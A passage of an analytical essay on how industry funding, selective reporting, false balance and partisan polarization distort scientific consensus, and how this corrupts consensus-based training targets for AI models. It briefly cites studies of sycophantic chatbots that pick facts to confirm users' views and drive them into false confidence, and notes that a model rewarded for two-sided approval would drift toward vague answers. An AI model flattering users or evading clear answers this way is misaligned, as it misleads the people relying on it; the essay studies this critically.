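A company can also get favourable results by choosing how strict a statistical test to apply. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that Meta, which owns Facebook, accepted a benefit to users' well-being under a lenient test of significance. Studies of the 2020 US election by Meta and outside academics applied a stricter one. They found a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, a result that failed the strict test but would have passed the lenient one. The problem is that the two findings were judged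 by different standards. The election researchers may have done nothing wrong, because strict tests are good practice when a study measures many outcomes.

### Paying honest scientists to do more of the same

Selective sharing doesn't change the scientists' own views, so anyone who asks them directly still gets the right answer. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a method, called industrial selection, that can change the scientific consensus itself. A company finds and funds honest researchers whose existing methods tend to give results it likes.

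Their main case concerns drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years and cost a lot. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle checked whether patients' heartbeats became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quick method. When Winkle found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept the views he had held before the companies hired him, and became influential. The quick method gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

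Holman and Bruner also simulated a community of 20 researchers comparing such a drug with no treatment. The drug succeeds 45 percent of the time and no treatment 50 percent, but each researcher's method shifts these figures up or down. When a researcher retires, the replacement copies a colleague's method, most likely a productive colleague's. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method biases results in the drug's favour by more than a set amount. Even low levels of funding significantly reduced the chance that the community would settle on no treatment, although the money changed no researcher's mind. Industrial selection failed only if all the researchers started with the same method, because the company then had nobody to favour.

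Public funding did not necessarily help. A public agency that rewarded the most productive researchers made the bias worse, because industry money had helped some of them become productive. Public funding did help when the agency ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity.

A developer who trained a model in 1985 to agree with expert consensus would probably have taught it to call these drugs effective. Consulting more experts would not have helped much, because researchers who received no company money had also adopted the quick method.

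Industrial selection may also affect research on technology. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that industry funding and collaboration were highly concentrated among a few academics. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, though companies might simply prefer to work with well-known people.

### Fair-minded reporting

Journalists also choose which findings the public sees, usually without wanting to mislead anyone. From 1949 to 1987, US regulators required broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way. To study the effect of such a rule, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was the policy-makers' only source. In each round the journalist reported one result favouring A and one favouring B. If a round produced no result favouring one side, the journalist reused an earlier one.

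Balanced reporting never left policy-makers better informed than reporting two results at random, and often left them much worse informed. They still moved towards the truth, but slowly. The earlier example shows why. Among ten-trial studies, the average result favouring B has about 3.6 more successes than failures, and the average contrary result has about 3.0 more failures than successes. A balanced pair therefore adds a surplus of only about half a success on average, while two studies picked at random add two, so readers of balanced coverage learn about a quarter as fast.

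Real newspapers did much the same with global warming. Boykoff and Boykoff classed as balanced 53 percent of the 340 articles in their sample that discussed what was causing the warming. In 1988 and 1989 most coverage had stressed the human contribution, as scientists did. Balanced accounts became the most common kind in 1990, when a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople became prominent in the news, even though the evidence for human influence was growing stronger.

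Boykoff and Boykoff also counted 78 percent of articles about what to do as balanced, and treated this as bias. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that false balance was a problem but objected that the study mixed up what the science says with what people ought to do about it. The objection seems right, since how quickly to cut emissions depends partly on values.

A natural remedy is to quote both sides but tell readers how many experts are on each. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this works. In one experiment, 393 Americans saw how a panel of economists had voted on one of four statements. For example, 93 percent of the panel agreed, and 2 percent disagreed, that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others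 also read one comment from an economist on each side.

The pair of comments made participants think the economists agreed less, mainly on the two statements where agreement was high. It also made them less likely to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Koehler found a similar effect with film reviews. People who read the best and worst review of each film were worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones, even when they could see a full count of the critics' verdicts.

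These effects were modest, and some of the film comparisons were not statistically significant. But Koehler had made the task easy by giving everyone exact numbers, which news stories rarely do. The experiments measured what people thought about experts' opinions, on subjects where few participants would have had strong views of their own. More people have strong views on climate change, but Northwestern University (2022) reported a study in which false balance could lead audiences to doubt that scientific consensus too.

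### How doubt seeps back into science

Scientists read newspapers and answer their critics, so public doubt may influence them too. *Seepage* (Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, 2015) argued that climate scientists had picked up assumptions and language from opponents of climate policy, sometimes while rebutting them. One psychological reason it suggested is that scientists who are used to being called alarmists may play down risks to avoid fitting the description. Another is that scientists who constantly hear a minority opinion may wrongly conclude that most of their colleagues share it. A third is that people tend to underestimate how much persuasion affects them.

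Their example is the supposed "pause" in global warming. For about a decade after 1998 the planet warmed more slowly than average, and contrarians claimed that warming had stopped. Scientists responded with more than 200 papers, many of them adopting the words "pause" or "hiatus". Earlier periods of unusually fast warming had prompted no such effort. In a summary on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky stressed that the research was sound and that none of it found that greenhouse warming had stopped. Scientists may also have studied the slowdown because they found it interesting, so this evidence for seepage is circumstantial.

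In *Influence and seepage*, Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in a simulation. A thousand simulated scientists and contrarians examined the real temperature record from 1950 to 2017 and discussed it with one another. The contrarians looked at only three years at a time and had a built-in bias against seeing warming. The scientists always reached the right conclusion in the end, but the contrarians delayed them in eight of nine settings. They caused no delay in the setting closest to the actual make-up of climate science, where they were 3 percent of the group and sent 3 percent of the messages. Around the time of the "pause", contrarians clearly delayed the scientists only if they sent at least 20 percent of the messages.

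The simulated public was more vulnerable. It remained unconvinced only when contrarians got far more attention than their numbers justified, as they do in balanced news coverage. For a developer relying on expert consensus, seepage is a milder problem than industrial selection because the experts' answer is still correct, though they may reach it later or word it more hesitantly than the evidence warrants.

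### Readers who know that someone chose the evidence

The policy-makers in the propaganda simulation calculate correctly from the results they see, but they don't consider why they were shown those results. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) identifies the same mistake in people who use chatbots that tend to agree with them. Even a rational person is misled when they treat examples chosen to fit their opinion as a fair sample of the world.

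A reader who knew how the propagandist worked could correct for the selection. In the earlier example, five contrary studies left a reader only 2 percent confident that B is better. But if the reader knows that scientists ran 20 studies and that the propagandist shares every contrary one, the reader can infer that the other 15 were ties or favoured B. If B were worse than A, about ten of the 20 studies should have been contrary, so the same five studies should leave this reader 89 percent confident that B is better.

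That calculation requires knowing the selection rule and the number of unseen studies, and the doctors who received the 1954 booklet knew neither. Suspecting a bias helps less. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users talking to a chatbot that picked whichever true fact best supported what they had just said. Users who knew the chatbot might be biased, and tried to work out how biased it was, were less likely than naive users to become confident in a falsehood, but some still did. A propagandist who always pushes the same way may be easier to see through than a chatbot that follows its user's opinions.

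Real people seem to be worse than simulated ones at allowing for unrepresentative evidence. Koehler cites an experiment in which participants watched an interview with a cruel prison guard and generalised from him to other guards, even when they knew he was unusually cruel. Distrust can also go too far. Weatherall and colleagues note that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources leave a community permanently split.

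Some of the propagandist's power in the simulation comes from double counting, because a policy-maker can hear a contrary result from the scientist who produced it and again from the propagandist, and count it both times. In the worked example, this reduces a well-informed reader's confidence from 95 to 53 percent. Weatherall and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that repetition does make evidence more influential. When they removed it, the overall pattern remained but the propagandist had less influence, particularly on policy-makers who heard from many scientists. The propagandist would have no effect on a policy-maker who heard from every scientist and ignored repeats.

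### From a possible cause to an actual one

Weatherall and colleagues say their model shows how propaganda could work but cannot by itself establish that it worked this way for tobacco. They combine it with the historical record to argue that the strategy was an important cause of the delay in regulating cigarettes. The record does show that the companies shared favourable research selectively. It is less clear that conditions suited this strategy, because the simulated propagandist does best when the true effect is small, and the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer is very strong. In the model, if B worked 70 percent of the time, only about 5 percent of ten-trial studies would be contrary. The companies may have benefited more from friendly experts and research on other causes of cancer than from chance results.

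Climate change fits the model even less well, because researchers share a few long temperature records instead of running many small, separate trials. In the simulation by Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, unbiased observers who looked at only three years of data at a time still eventually accepted that the planet was warming. Picking out short cooling spells wasn't enough to keep them in doubt. Selective sharing is probably a greater danger in fields such as nutrition, where effects are often small and either side can usually find another small study to support it.

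## Why belief about climate science split by party

In 2001, just over half of Republicans and almost three-quarters of Democrats blamed human activity for global warming. By 2026, nearly all Democrats did, but fewer than three in ten Republicans did. The propagandist in the simulations misleads anyone who listens, so selective sharing can't by itself explain why Republicans grew more doubtful while Democrats grew more certain.

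### What the polls show

Every March, Gallup asks about 1,000 American adults whether rising temperatures are due more to "the effects of pollution from human activities" or to "natural changes in the environment". The party figures below come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* and Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), which reports a similar survey from the same month. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) gives Gallup's national figure for 2001.

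| Share blaming human activity | Gallup, 2001 | Gallup, 2026 | Pew, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% | 75% |
| Independents | 59% | 65% | counted with the party they lean to |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% | 21% |
| All adults | 61% | 64% | 48% |

In Gallup's series, the gap between the parties grew from 20 points to 62. Belief fell by 24 points among Republicans and rose by 18 among Democrats, so explaining only Republican doubt leaves out much of the split. The national figure rose by just three points, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the split.

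Pew's figures are lower mainly because Pew gives people more ways to answer. Gallup offers two causes, and only 3 percent of people chose neither. Pew also lets people say that there is no solid evidence of warming (12 percent) or that they are not sure (17 percent). Among the Pew respondents who named a cause, 69 percent named human activity, close to Gallup's 64 percent. That share was 89 percent for Democrats and 36 percent for Republicans.

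The two series differ over the past decade. Gallup's Republican figure fell from 43 percent in 2016 to 28 percent in 2026, while Pew found no change among Republicans over that period. Gallup's 2016 reading was eight points above the previous year's, and a subsample of perhaps 300 Republicans can be off by five or six points by chance. Chance can't explain the whole decline since 2001, but it may explain some of the recent drop.

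### Changing minds, changing parties and changing positions

Partisan sorting is the process by which party membership and views on an issue come to line up. People can adopt their party's view or switch to a party that shares theirs. Party leaders can also move apart, which gives voters a reason to do either.

These processes are hard to tell apart in polls like Gallup's because Gallup interviews a new sample each year instead of following the same people. Suppose nobody changed their mind after 2001 and the Republican Party stayed the same size. For the Republican figure to fall from 52 percent to 28, 24 of every 100 Republicans, all of whom accepted the human cause, would have had to leave and be replaced by 24 people who doubted it. That is a lot of movement, but it could have happened over 25 years, and it would have left the national figure flat, roughly as Gallup found.

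Switching parties can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't change the national total, which fell from 58 percent in 2008 to 50 percent in 2010. Chance would rarely produce a drop that large in samples of about a thousand. Some people must have changed their minds, including Democrats, whose figure fell from 72 to 68 percent while the Republican figure fell from 40 to 31.

New generations of voters don't explain the decline in belief among Republicans either. Pew found that about four in ten Republicans under 30 blame human activity for climate change, compared with 8 percent of those aged 65 and over, so the arrival of younger Republicans should have raised the party's average.

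Some of the change may have had little to do with climate. If moderates leave a party over taxes or abortion, its average view on climate can change even if no one was thinking about climate. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, notes that for much of the twentieth century many Southern Democrats were more conservative than Republicans in the Northeast. Moderates later became scarce in the Republican Party, and conservative white Southerners left the Democrats. By 2016, according to Dunlap and colleagues, 90 percent of liberal Democrats but only 29 percent of conservative Republicans blamed human activity for climate change. A review that Megan Mullin discussed with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, also finds that climate opinion followed the wider polarization of American politics.

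Shifts among party leaders are easier to date because Congress records its votes. In 1990, 89 senators and 401 House members voted for stronger air-pollution laws. Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, co-sponsored the House bill. In 2015, as chairman of the Senate's environment committee, he brought a snowball onto the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. Air pollution and climate change are different problems, but the parties' voting records diverged on environmental issues generally. By 2013, the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress were more than 70 points apart on the League of Conservation Voters' 100-point scale.

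In the early 1990s, conservatives began fighting what became the Kyoto Protocol, partly by challenging the science. The public divided later. In 1997, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 76 and 42 percent. This order suggests that voters followed leaders, though voters and activists also put pressure on leaders. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who had advocated a bipartisan carbon tax, lost his party's primary in 2010.

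### The case for organised denial

McCright and Dunlap, whose 2011 article traced the growing partisan split through 2010, have long argued that the conservative movement was the main force behind denial of climate science. In their account, conservatives feared the regulation that climate policy would bring, so they challenged the science that justified it. Fossil-fuel companies, foundations, think tanks and conservative media spread these doubts, and the Republican Party then adopted them.

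Much of the evidence concerns what these organisations wrote. In an early study, McCright and Dunlap read 224 documents that 14 conservative think tanks posted between 1990 and 1997. According to *Foundations of climate change denial*, they found three main claims: that the evidence for warming was weak or wrong, that warming would be beneficial, and that policies to prevent it would do more harm than good. The think tanks gave readers factual as well as economic reasons to oppose the treaty.

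Justin Farrell, a researcher at Yale, tried to connect such writing with corporate funding. According to the World Economic Forum (2015), he collected all 40,785 texts that a set of contrarian organisations produced about climate change between 1993 and 2013, and used a computer to find their themes. Some themes, such as the idea that climate change is cyclical, became more dominant among organisations with corporate funding. *Scientific Consensus and Corporate Influence* (2015), a blog post about the study, adds that the funded organisations tended to link their messages together, while the others did not.

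In a companion paper, Farrell (2016) mapped 4,556 people with ties to 164 contrarian organisations and measured how closely the organisations' texts resembled texts from the news media and politics. The measure, cosine similarity, is close to 1 when two texts have much the same pattern of themes and close to 0 when they have little in common. It can detect shared language but not who borrowed from whom.

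Farrell's findings are correlations, so they don't show whether companies paid organisations to say certain things or paid those that were already saying them, as drug companies did when they backed researchers whose methods they liked. A later study, *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, tried to link particular claims to particular donors, but gaps in the funding records left it with only 14 observations.

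Experiments give better evidence that denial can change what readers believe. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (Stecuła, Cook and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which people learned that 97 percent of climate scientists agree on the human cause but also saw material disputing it. Their estimate of the consensus didn't change, so the denial had cancelled out the accurate figure. Dunlap and colleagues cite another experiment in which a denial message reduced belief in climate change, while appeals to economic opportunity or national security had no effect.

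One possible explanation for why Republicans became more doubtful and Democrats did not is that people who disliked government regulation found it easier to deny the science, since accepting it seemed to commit them to more regulation. Stecuła and colleagues report that a belief in free markets is one of the best predictors of climate denial, but they also see problems with treating ideology as the whole explanation. Republicans once held much the same views on climate as Democrats, and today they are less supportive than Democrats even of carbon taxes, which work through markets.

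### The case for party leaders

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about which view belongs to which side. Few voters read climate research, and following a trusted politician is much easier. If party cues caused the split, it should be widest among people who follow politics most closely, because they know best what their leaders think.

The party split is wider among people with college degrees. In Gallup's polls from 2009 to 2016, 83 percent of Democrats with a degree blamed human activity for global warming, compared with 70 percent of those without one. Among Republicans, 32 percent of those with a degree did, compared with 38 percent of those without. Pew's 2026 survey found that education made a large difference among Democrats and none among Republicans. Lack of schooling is therefore a poor explanation for Republican doubt, though educated Republicans may also read more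 of what the think tanks publish.

Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle (2017) studied how public concern about climate change from 2001 to 2013 related to leaders' cues and media coverage. Brulle has contributed to both explanations, as he also compiled data on the funding of denial groups. Stecuła and colleagues reviewed studies of this type and report that politicians' messages influenced concern more than scientific journal articles or people's own experience of climate effects did.

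Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecuła asked in 2018 whether party leaders or manufactured doubt dominated the information Americans received about climate change. They found that when climate coverage rose after Al Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*, professional doubters were not especially prominent. News organisations mostly carried messages from Democrats, who consistently supported the science. Republican messages were fewer and more ambiguous until the Tea Party, a populist movement on the Republican right, emerged in 2009.

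Before 2009, Republican voters seem to have had few cues on climate science from their own leaders, so it is hard to explain their views as simple copying. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, proposed that they were reacting against Democrats. The study combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986, and used automated analysis of news coverage to track possible causes, including what each party's leaders said. Cues from leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. On this account, Republicans became more sceptical partly because Democrats such as Gore had made climate change their cause.

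A correlation over time can't establish that party cues cause scepticism, because several things happened at once. Around 2009 Democrats were promoting a climate bill, opponents were campaigning against it, and the country was in a deep recession. Backlash also can't explain why Democrats' belief fell between 2008 and 2010. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment that showed party cues to 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They take the results as further evidence that the cues cause scepticism. The experiment avoids the timing problem, but reading a cue in a survey is different from hearing about Gore for years.

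Party cues in ordinary news may be weaker than experiments suggest. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that cues taken from real news coverage barely changed most people's policy views. Skytte studied policy views rather than factual beliefs, and small effects could add up over twenty years of coverage. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful about attributing the whole split to what politicians said on the news.

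Many conservatives also reject evolution, despite scientific agreement about it. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives, but made no difference to their views on evolution. Those views presumably come from elsewhere, such as religious upbringing. So a political divide over a scientific finding doesn't show that party leaders caused it, let alone that anyone planned it. A better sign of their influence is that doubt is greatest among people who follow politics closely, though this evidence is limited because news about climate change featured industry-backed experts as well as politicians.

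### Campaigns that worked through party leaders

Defenders of the organised-denial explanation can reply that the campaigns influenced voters by influencing politicians first. For example, an oil company might pay for a think-tank report, a senator might repeat its claims, and voters might believe the senator. A study comparing the influence of senators and think tanks would then attribute the effect to the senator, even though the voters would never have heard the claim without the company's money. If the campaigns worked this way, finding few professional doubters in the news would not be evidence that their work had little effect.

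Dunlap and colleagues describe a network of wealthy conservatives, led by Charles and David Koch, that funded organisations to support Republican candidates and push them towards very conservative positions. One of these organisations, Americans for Prosperity, was a major force behind the Tea Party and helped turn general anger at the government against the climate bill in 2009. Mitt Romney faced similar pressure as a presidential candidate. After he accepted the basic science of climate change at a public meeting, critics warned that this was "untenable for a Republican".

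International comparisons also suggest that economic interests matter. According to Stecuła and colleagues, belief in climate change tends to divide left from right in countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels, such as the United States, Australia and Brazil, while the divide is weaker or absent elsewhere. They interpret this as a sign of campaigns by industries with a lot to lose. But voters in those countries also have more to lose, including jobs, and may resist bad news about fossil fuels even without a campaign.

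The reply is persuasive about Republican leaders but less so about backlash. Gore was not repeating anything from a think tank, and some Republicans might have turned against a cause led by a Democratic former vice president regardless of what Exxon did. Denial campaigns may have mattered most by giving these Republicans a respectable way to disagree, since a voter who dislikes Gore still needs a reason to think he is wrong. Stecuła has moved towards this kind of combined view. The 2025 chapter describes misinformation as a collaboration between organised interests and individuals who already have reasons to want to believe it.

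### How much of the split was intended

The documents show that companies intended to create doubt, but they contain much less evidence that companies intended to divide the parties. The oil industry's 1998 plan defined victory in terms of "average citizens", without singling out Republicans. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Geoffrey Supran, who co-wrote the studies of Exxon's documents, accused the oil industry of a campaign to "scare and confuse the public and politicians". A company with that aim would have no obvious reason to want doubt to spread in only one party.

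Luntz's 2002 memo comes closer, because it advised one party on what to say about the science. But according to Guber, Republican candidates were coached that year to oppose climate policy without unduly offending voters. A strategist who wanted to make views on climate change a sign of party loyalty would have had less reason to worry about offending them.

In a bolder claim, quoted by *Scientific Consensus and Corporate Influence*, Farrell wrote that the counter-movement's messages "aimed, at the very least, at creating ideological polarization". Farrell inferred this aim from the content and pattern of published texts, which are weaker evidence of intent than private plans would be. Dunlap and McCright have also argued that conservative activists managed to make climate change a "litmus test" of cultural politics, but the activists may have done so while wanting only to defeat a bill.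 Stecuła and colleagues warn that intent is very difficult to assess because people can spread false claims they sincerely believe.

Good evidence of strategic polarization would include a plan that listed dividing the parties over the science as a goal, or records of a campaign choosing slogans because tests showed that they pushed the two parties apart. Records of donors offering politicians money to reject a scientific finding would also count. So would a campaign that deliberately presented the finding as the other party's belief, for example by putting Gore's face on it after learning that this made Republicans doubt it.

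Ordinary party competition can produce much of the same pattern in the polls. Parties disagree about what climate policy should cost and who should pay. On the evening of Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009, Republican leaders met to plan how to undermine the new administration, as opposition parties often do. Having decided to fight the president's main proposals, they were likely to fight the climate bill too, and disputing the science was one way to do it. Gore's campaigning also helped tie the issue to the Democratic Party, though he presumably hoped to convince everyone.

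The donors' pressure on Republican candidates is the hardest evidence to classify as strategic polarization or something else. The donors deliberately narrowed what one party's politicians could safely say about a factual question, which is most of what strategic polarization requires. But wanting to block regulation would have been reason enough to do this, and the public split could have been a by-product. Raters who learned their view from a party respond the same way whether or not anyone planned the split, so it damages a training target equally in either case.

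The lawsuits against Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute might uncover plans to divide Democrats and Republicans over climate science, if any exist. The plaintiffs may not look very hard for such plans, because they need to show that companies deceived people about climate change, but not that anyone wanted the two parties to disagree.

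## What a party split does to midpoints, medians and two-sided approval

Between 2001 and 2026, the share of Democrats telling Gallup that human activity is the main cause of global warming rose from 72 to 90 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 52 to 28 percent. The midpoint between the parties fell only from 62 to 59 percent. If a developer accepted an answer only when at least half of each party approved of it, an answer that accurately named human activity as the main cause would probably have passed in 2001 but would fail now.

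A much smaller split would have blocked the answer. In 2001, a fall of three points among Republicans would have been enough. If Republicans are about a third of adults, that is about one American adult in a hundred. The test counts only the two parties, so independents don't affect the result. Breaking the national majority of 61 percent would have taken a fall of 12 points among all adults.

These figures are only an illustration, because agreeing with a statement in a poll is not the same as approving of an AI's answer. Some doubters might approve of a well-sourced answer they don't believe, and some believers might find it preachy. The result also depends on the approval threshold the developer chooses. The accurate answer would still pass if the threshold were 25 percent in each party, but it would have failed even in 2001 if the threshold were 60 percent.

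### Drift under a midpoint target

The poll figures show how many people hold a view. A midpoint target needs positions on a scale, such as the percentage of recent warming caused by people. Based on figures from Forster and colleagues, that percentage is about 98, with an uncertainty range of roughly 79 to 119. A figure above 100 would mean that natural influences alone had cooled the planet slightly. The raters' positions in the examples below are invented.

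Suppose one camp says 100 and the other says 80. The midpoint is 90, which is only slightly low. If the second camp then moves to 20, the midpoint falls to 60, although the evidence has not changed. This is drift, a change in the target caused by a change in people's positions. The target moves one point for every two points that one camp moves, however small that camp is. Party leaders can therefore cause drift by persuading only their own followers, who are probably the easiest for them to persuade.

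A camp can also move the midpoint by misstating its position. If the first camp says 100 and the second wants the result to be 80, the second can declare 60, because 60 and 100 average to 80. The first camp can't offset this by declaring a higher number, because 100 is the top of the scale. In general, a camp gets the result it wants by declaring twice that result minus the other camp's position, as long as that number is on the scale.

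*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) analyzes what happens when everyone behaves this way under an averaging rule. In equilibrium, when nobody can get a result they prefer by changing only their own declaration, people typically declare one end of the scale or the other. If the two camps want 100 and 20, they will declare 100 and 0, and the result will be 50 instead of the honest 60.

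Renault and Trannoy also found that when average opinion is near one end of the scale, people who want a result nearer the centre have much more power, because only they have room to exaggerate. This is a problem for questions like the cause of warming, where the evidence is near the end of the scale.

Real people may exaggerate less than this. French firms may divide their training tax among several schools but typically give it all to one, as the theory predicts, though a small firm might do that just to save paperwork. Renault and Trannoy also cite an experiment by Marchese and Montefiori (2010), in which participants did not misreport very strongly and the results fell between the honest and the fully strategic outcomes. An organised group that tells its members what to enter would probably get closer to the theoretical worst case.

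### What a median can resist

*Life and Letters of Francis Galton* describes a 1907 paper in which the Victorian scientist also objected to averages. He considered a jury setting damages and a committee choosing a sum of money. He thought each member should have equal authority, and he recommended the median because an average gives cranks more power the more extreme their figures are.

Five invented raters show the difference.

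| Situation | Positions | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 100, 95, 90, 80, 70 | 87 | 90 |
| The lowest rater declares 0 | 100, 95, 90, 80, 0 | 73 | 90 |
| A campaign persuades the top two raters that the answer is 50 | 90, 80, 70, 50, 50 | 68 | 70 |

The rater at 70 wants a result below 90 but can't get one by lying. Declaring 0 leaves this rater below the median, so the median stays at 90. Only a declaration above 90 could change the median, and that would raise it.

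Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved a more general result for single-peaked preferences, where each person has a favourite position and likes a result less the further it moves from that favourite in either direction. Moulin considered rules that ask people only for their favourite, treat everyone alike, and never pick a result if another would suit someone better and nobody worse. Every strategyproof rule of this kind takes the median of people's favourites, sometimes along with fixed ballots that the designer adds in advance and that number fewer than the voters. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) builds on the same formula to combine experts' beliefs.

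The fixed ballots show that a strategyproof rule can still give an inaccurate answer. If a designer adds four ballots at 0 to the five raters' own, the median of all nine is always the lowest rater's answer. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) confirms that a rule that always picks the position at one end is strategyproof. A rater who wants 70 gains nothing by lying, but if even one rater sincerely wants 0, the result is 0. A designer could instead add two ballots at 98, the value the evidence supports. The median would then be 95 with honest raters, and would fall only to 80 after the campaign in the table. But the developer would have to judge the evidence to know where to put those ballots, and a consensus-based target was supposed to avoid that judgment.

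Moulin's result doesn't help against persuasion, because the two raters who moved to 50 were reporting what they believed. But a campaign can lower the median only by persuading people at or above it. Moving the raters at 80 and 70 to 0 would leave the median at 90, so a party that only hardens its own minority doesn't change the median. Manufactured doubt aimed at the general public is therefore a bigger threat to a median than polarization within the smaller camp.

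A median can change sharply when the two camps are nearly equal in size. If 51 people say 100 and 49 say 20, the median is 100. If two people switch sides, the median drops to 20, while the average only falls from 60.8 to 59.2. Replacing two raters could have the same effect. Renault and Trannoy see this stability as an advantage of averages, since a very polarised society may want a compromise. But on the cause of warming, an average of about 60 is wrong whichever camp is larger, while the median is right when the accurate camp is in the majority.

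The median's protection against lying is also incomplete. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) points out that real voters may not have single-peaked preferences. For example, the rater at 100 might prefer a result of 80 to one of 90 because they think a plainly wrong answer is more likely to be corrected. This rater would move the median from 90 to 80 by declaring 0.

### Veto and vagueness under two-sided approval

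Two-sided approval lets each camp veto answers. Political scientists have studied a similar problem among governments, which often act only by unanimous consent. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, discuss Arild Underdal's claim that such a group can do only what its least enthusiastic member will accept. They also describe George Tsebelis's theory of veto players, which predicts that members can all support fewer changes when their preferences are further apart. If the same is true of raters, polarization reduces the number of answers that can pass, even if nobody tries to block anything.

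Hovi and Sprinz are more optimistic than Underdal about governments, partly because reluctant ones can be bought off or shamed. In the 1980s an isolated British government eventually accepted European limits on pollution from large combustion plants. Raters who score answers separately can't bargain with or pressure each other like this.

Unanimity can also protect a measure once it is in place, because removing it needs everyone's consent too. The effect of two-sided approval therefore depends on whether approval has to be renewed. If a developer collects fresh approval for each new model, the accurate answer that passed in 2001 is gone by 2026. If an approved answer stays until both camps reject it, the accurate answer survives, but so would any mistake both camps once accepted.

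A weaker answer may win approval from both sides when the accurate one doesn't. Gallup's 2026 poll gives some idea of how weak it would have to be.

| Statement | Democrats who agree | Republicans who agree | Majority in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising temperatures are due more to human pollution than to natural changes | 90% | 28% | No |
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 82% | 28% | No |
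| The effects have begun or will begin some day | up to 98% | up to 64% | Probably |

The last row counts everyone who did not say that the effects will never happen, so it may include a few people with no opinion. Even so, a model rewarded for the strongest statement that passes would learn to say that warming will have effects at some point. That statement is true but vague, because it leaves out the cause and doesn't say that anything has happened yet. If the accurate camp refuses to approve such a weak answer, nothing passes.

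The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has worked under similar pressure, because governments must agree on the summaries of its reports. Houghton, who co-chaired its Madrid meeting in November 1995, described the negotiations in *Madrid 1995* (2008). At the meeting, the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, worked closely with delegates from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted to change "more convincing evidence" of a human effect to "some preliminary evidence". After an hour and a half, the meeting settled on "more convincing recent evidence", with a footnote recording the two countries' dissent, which they later withdrew.

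Delegates also disagreed about how to describe the human influence on climate. They considered "appreciable", "detectable" and "measurable", among other words, and at a late stage chose "discernible". This was a weaker claim than "appreciable", because a discernible influence can still be small.

Houghton thought the meeting had made no bad compromises and had produced a text clearer and more accurate than the draft. He helped run the meeting, so he was not neutral, but the changes he describes do seem small. The delegates had to argue from a long scientific report, and the footnote let two countries object without stopping everyone else. Raters who only click "approve" or "disapprove" do not have to defend their choices with evidence.

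Governments have continued to alter the summaries. In 2023, China, the United States and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that significantly changed one, according to The Japan Times. Negotiators don't approve the much longer technical report line by line, so it is a better source for a developer who wants to know what the experts think.

### Who gains from drift, a veto or vagueness

A drifting midpoint helps someone who wants a particular wrong number accepted. A company arguing that it should pay for only part of the damage from warming would benefit if the accepted human share of warming fell from 90 to 60 percent. It would have to keep at least one camp far from the evidence, because the midpoint recovers if that camp returns to its earlier position.

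A company that wants to look reasonable benefits from vagueness. It can say publicly that the climate is changing, and so avoid accusations of denial, while AI models give no definite answer about the cause. The tobacco strategy that Fred Panzer praised in 1972 also let companies benefit from doubt without outright denial.

Requiring approval from both parties gives each a veto, which is the best result for anyone who only wants delay. They can block the accurate answer for as long as they keep one party's approval below the threshold, without convincing anyone of a rival explanation or even having one. A model with no approved answer might fall back on whatever its earlier training made likely, which could still be accurate. But if the developer also rewards it for avoiding unapproved claims, it will probably say that people disagree, and legislators who would rather wait can quote that.

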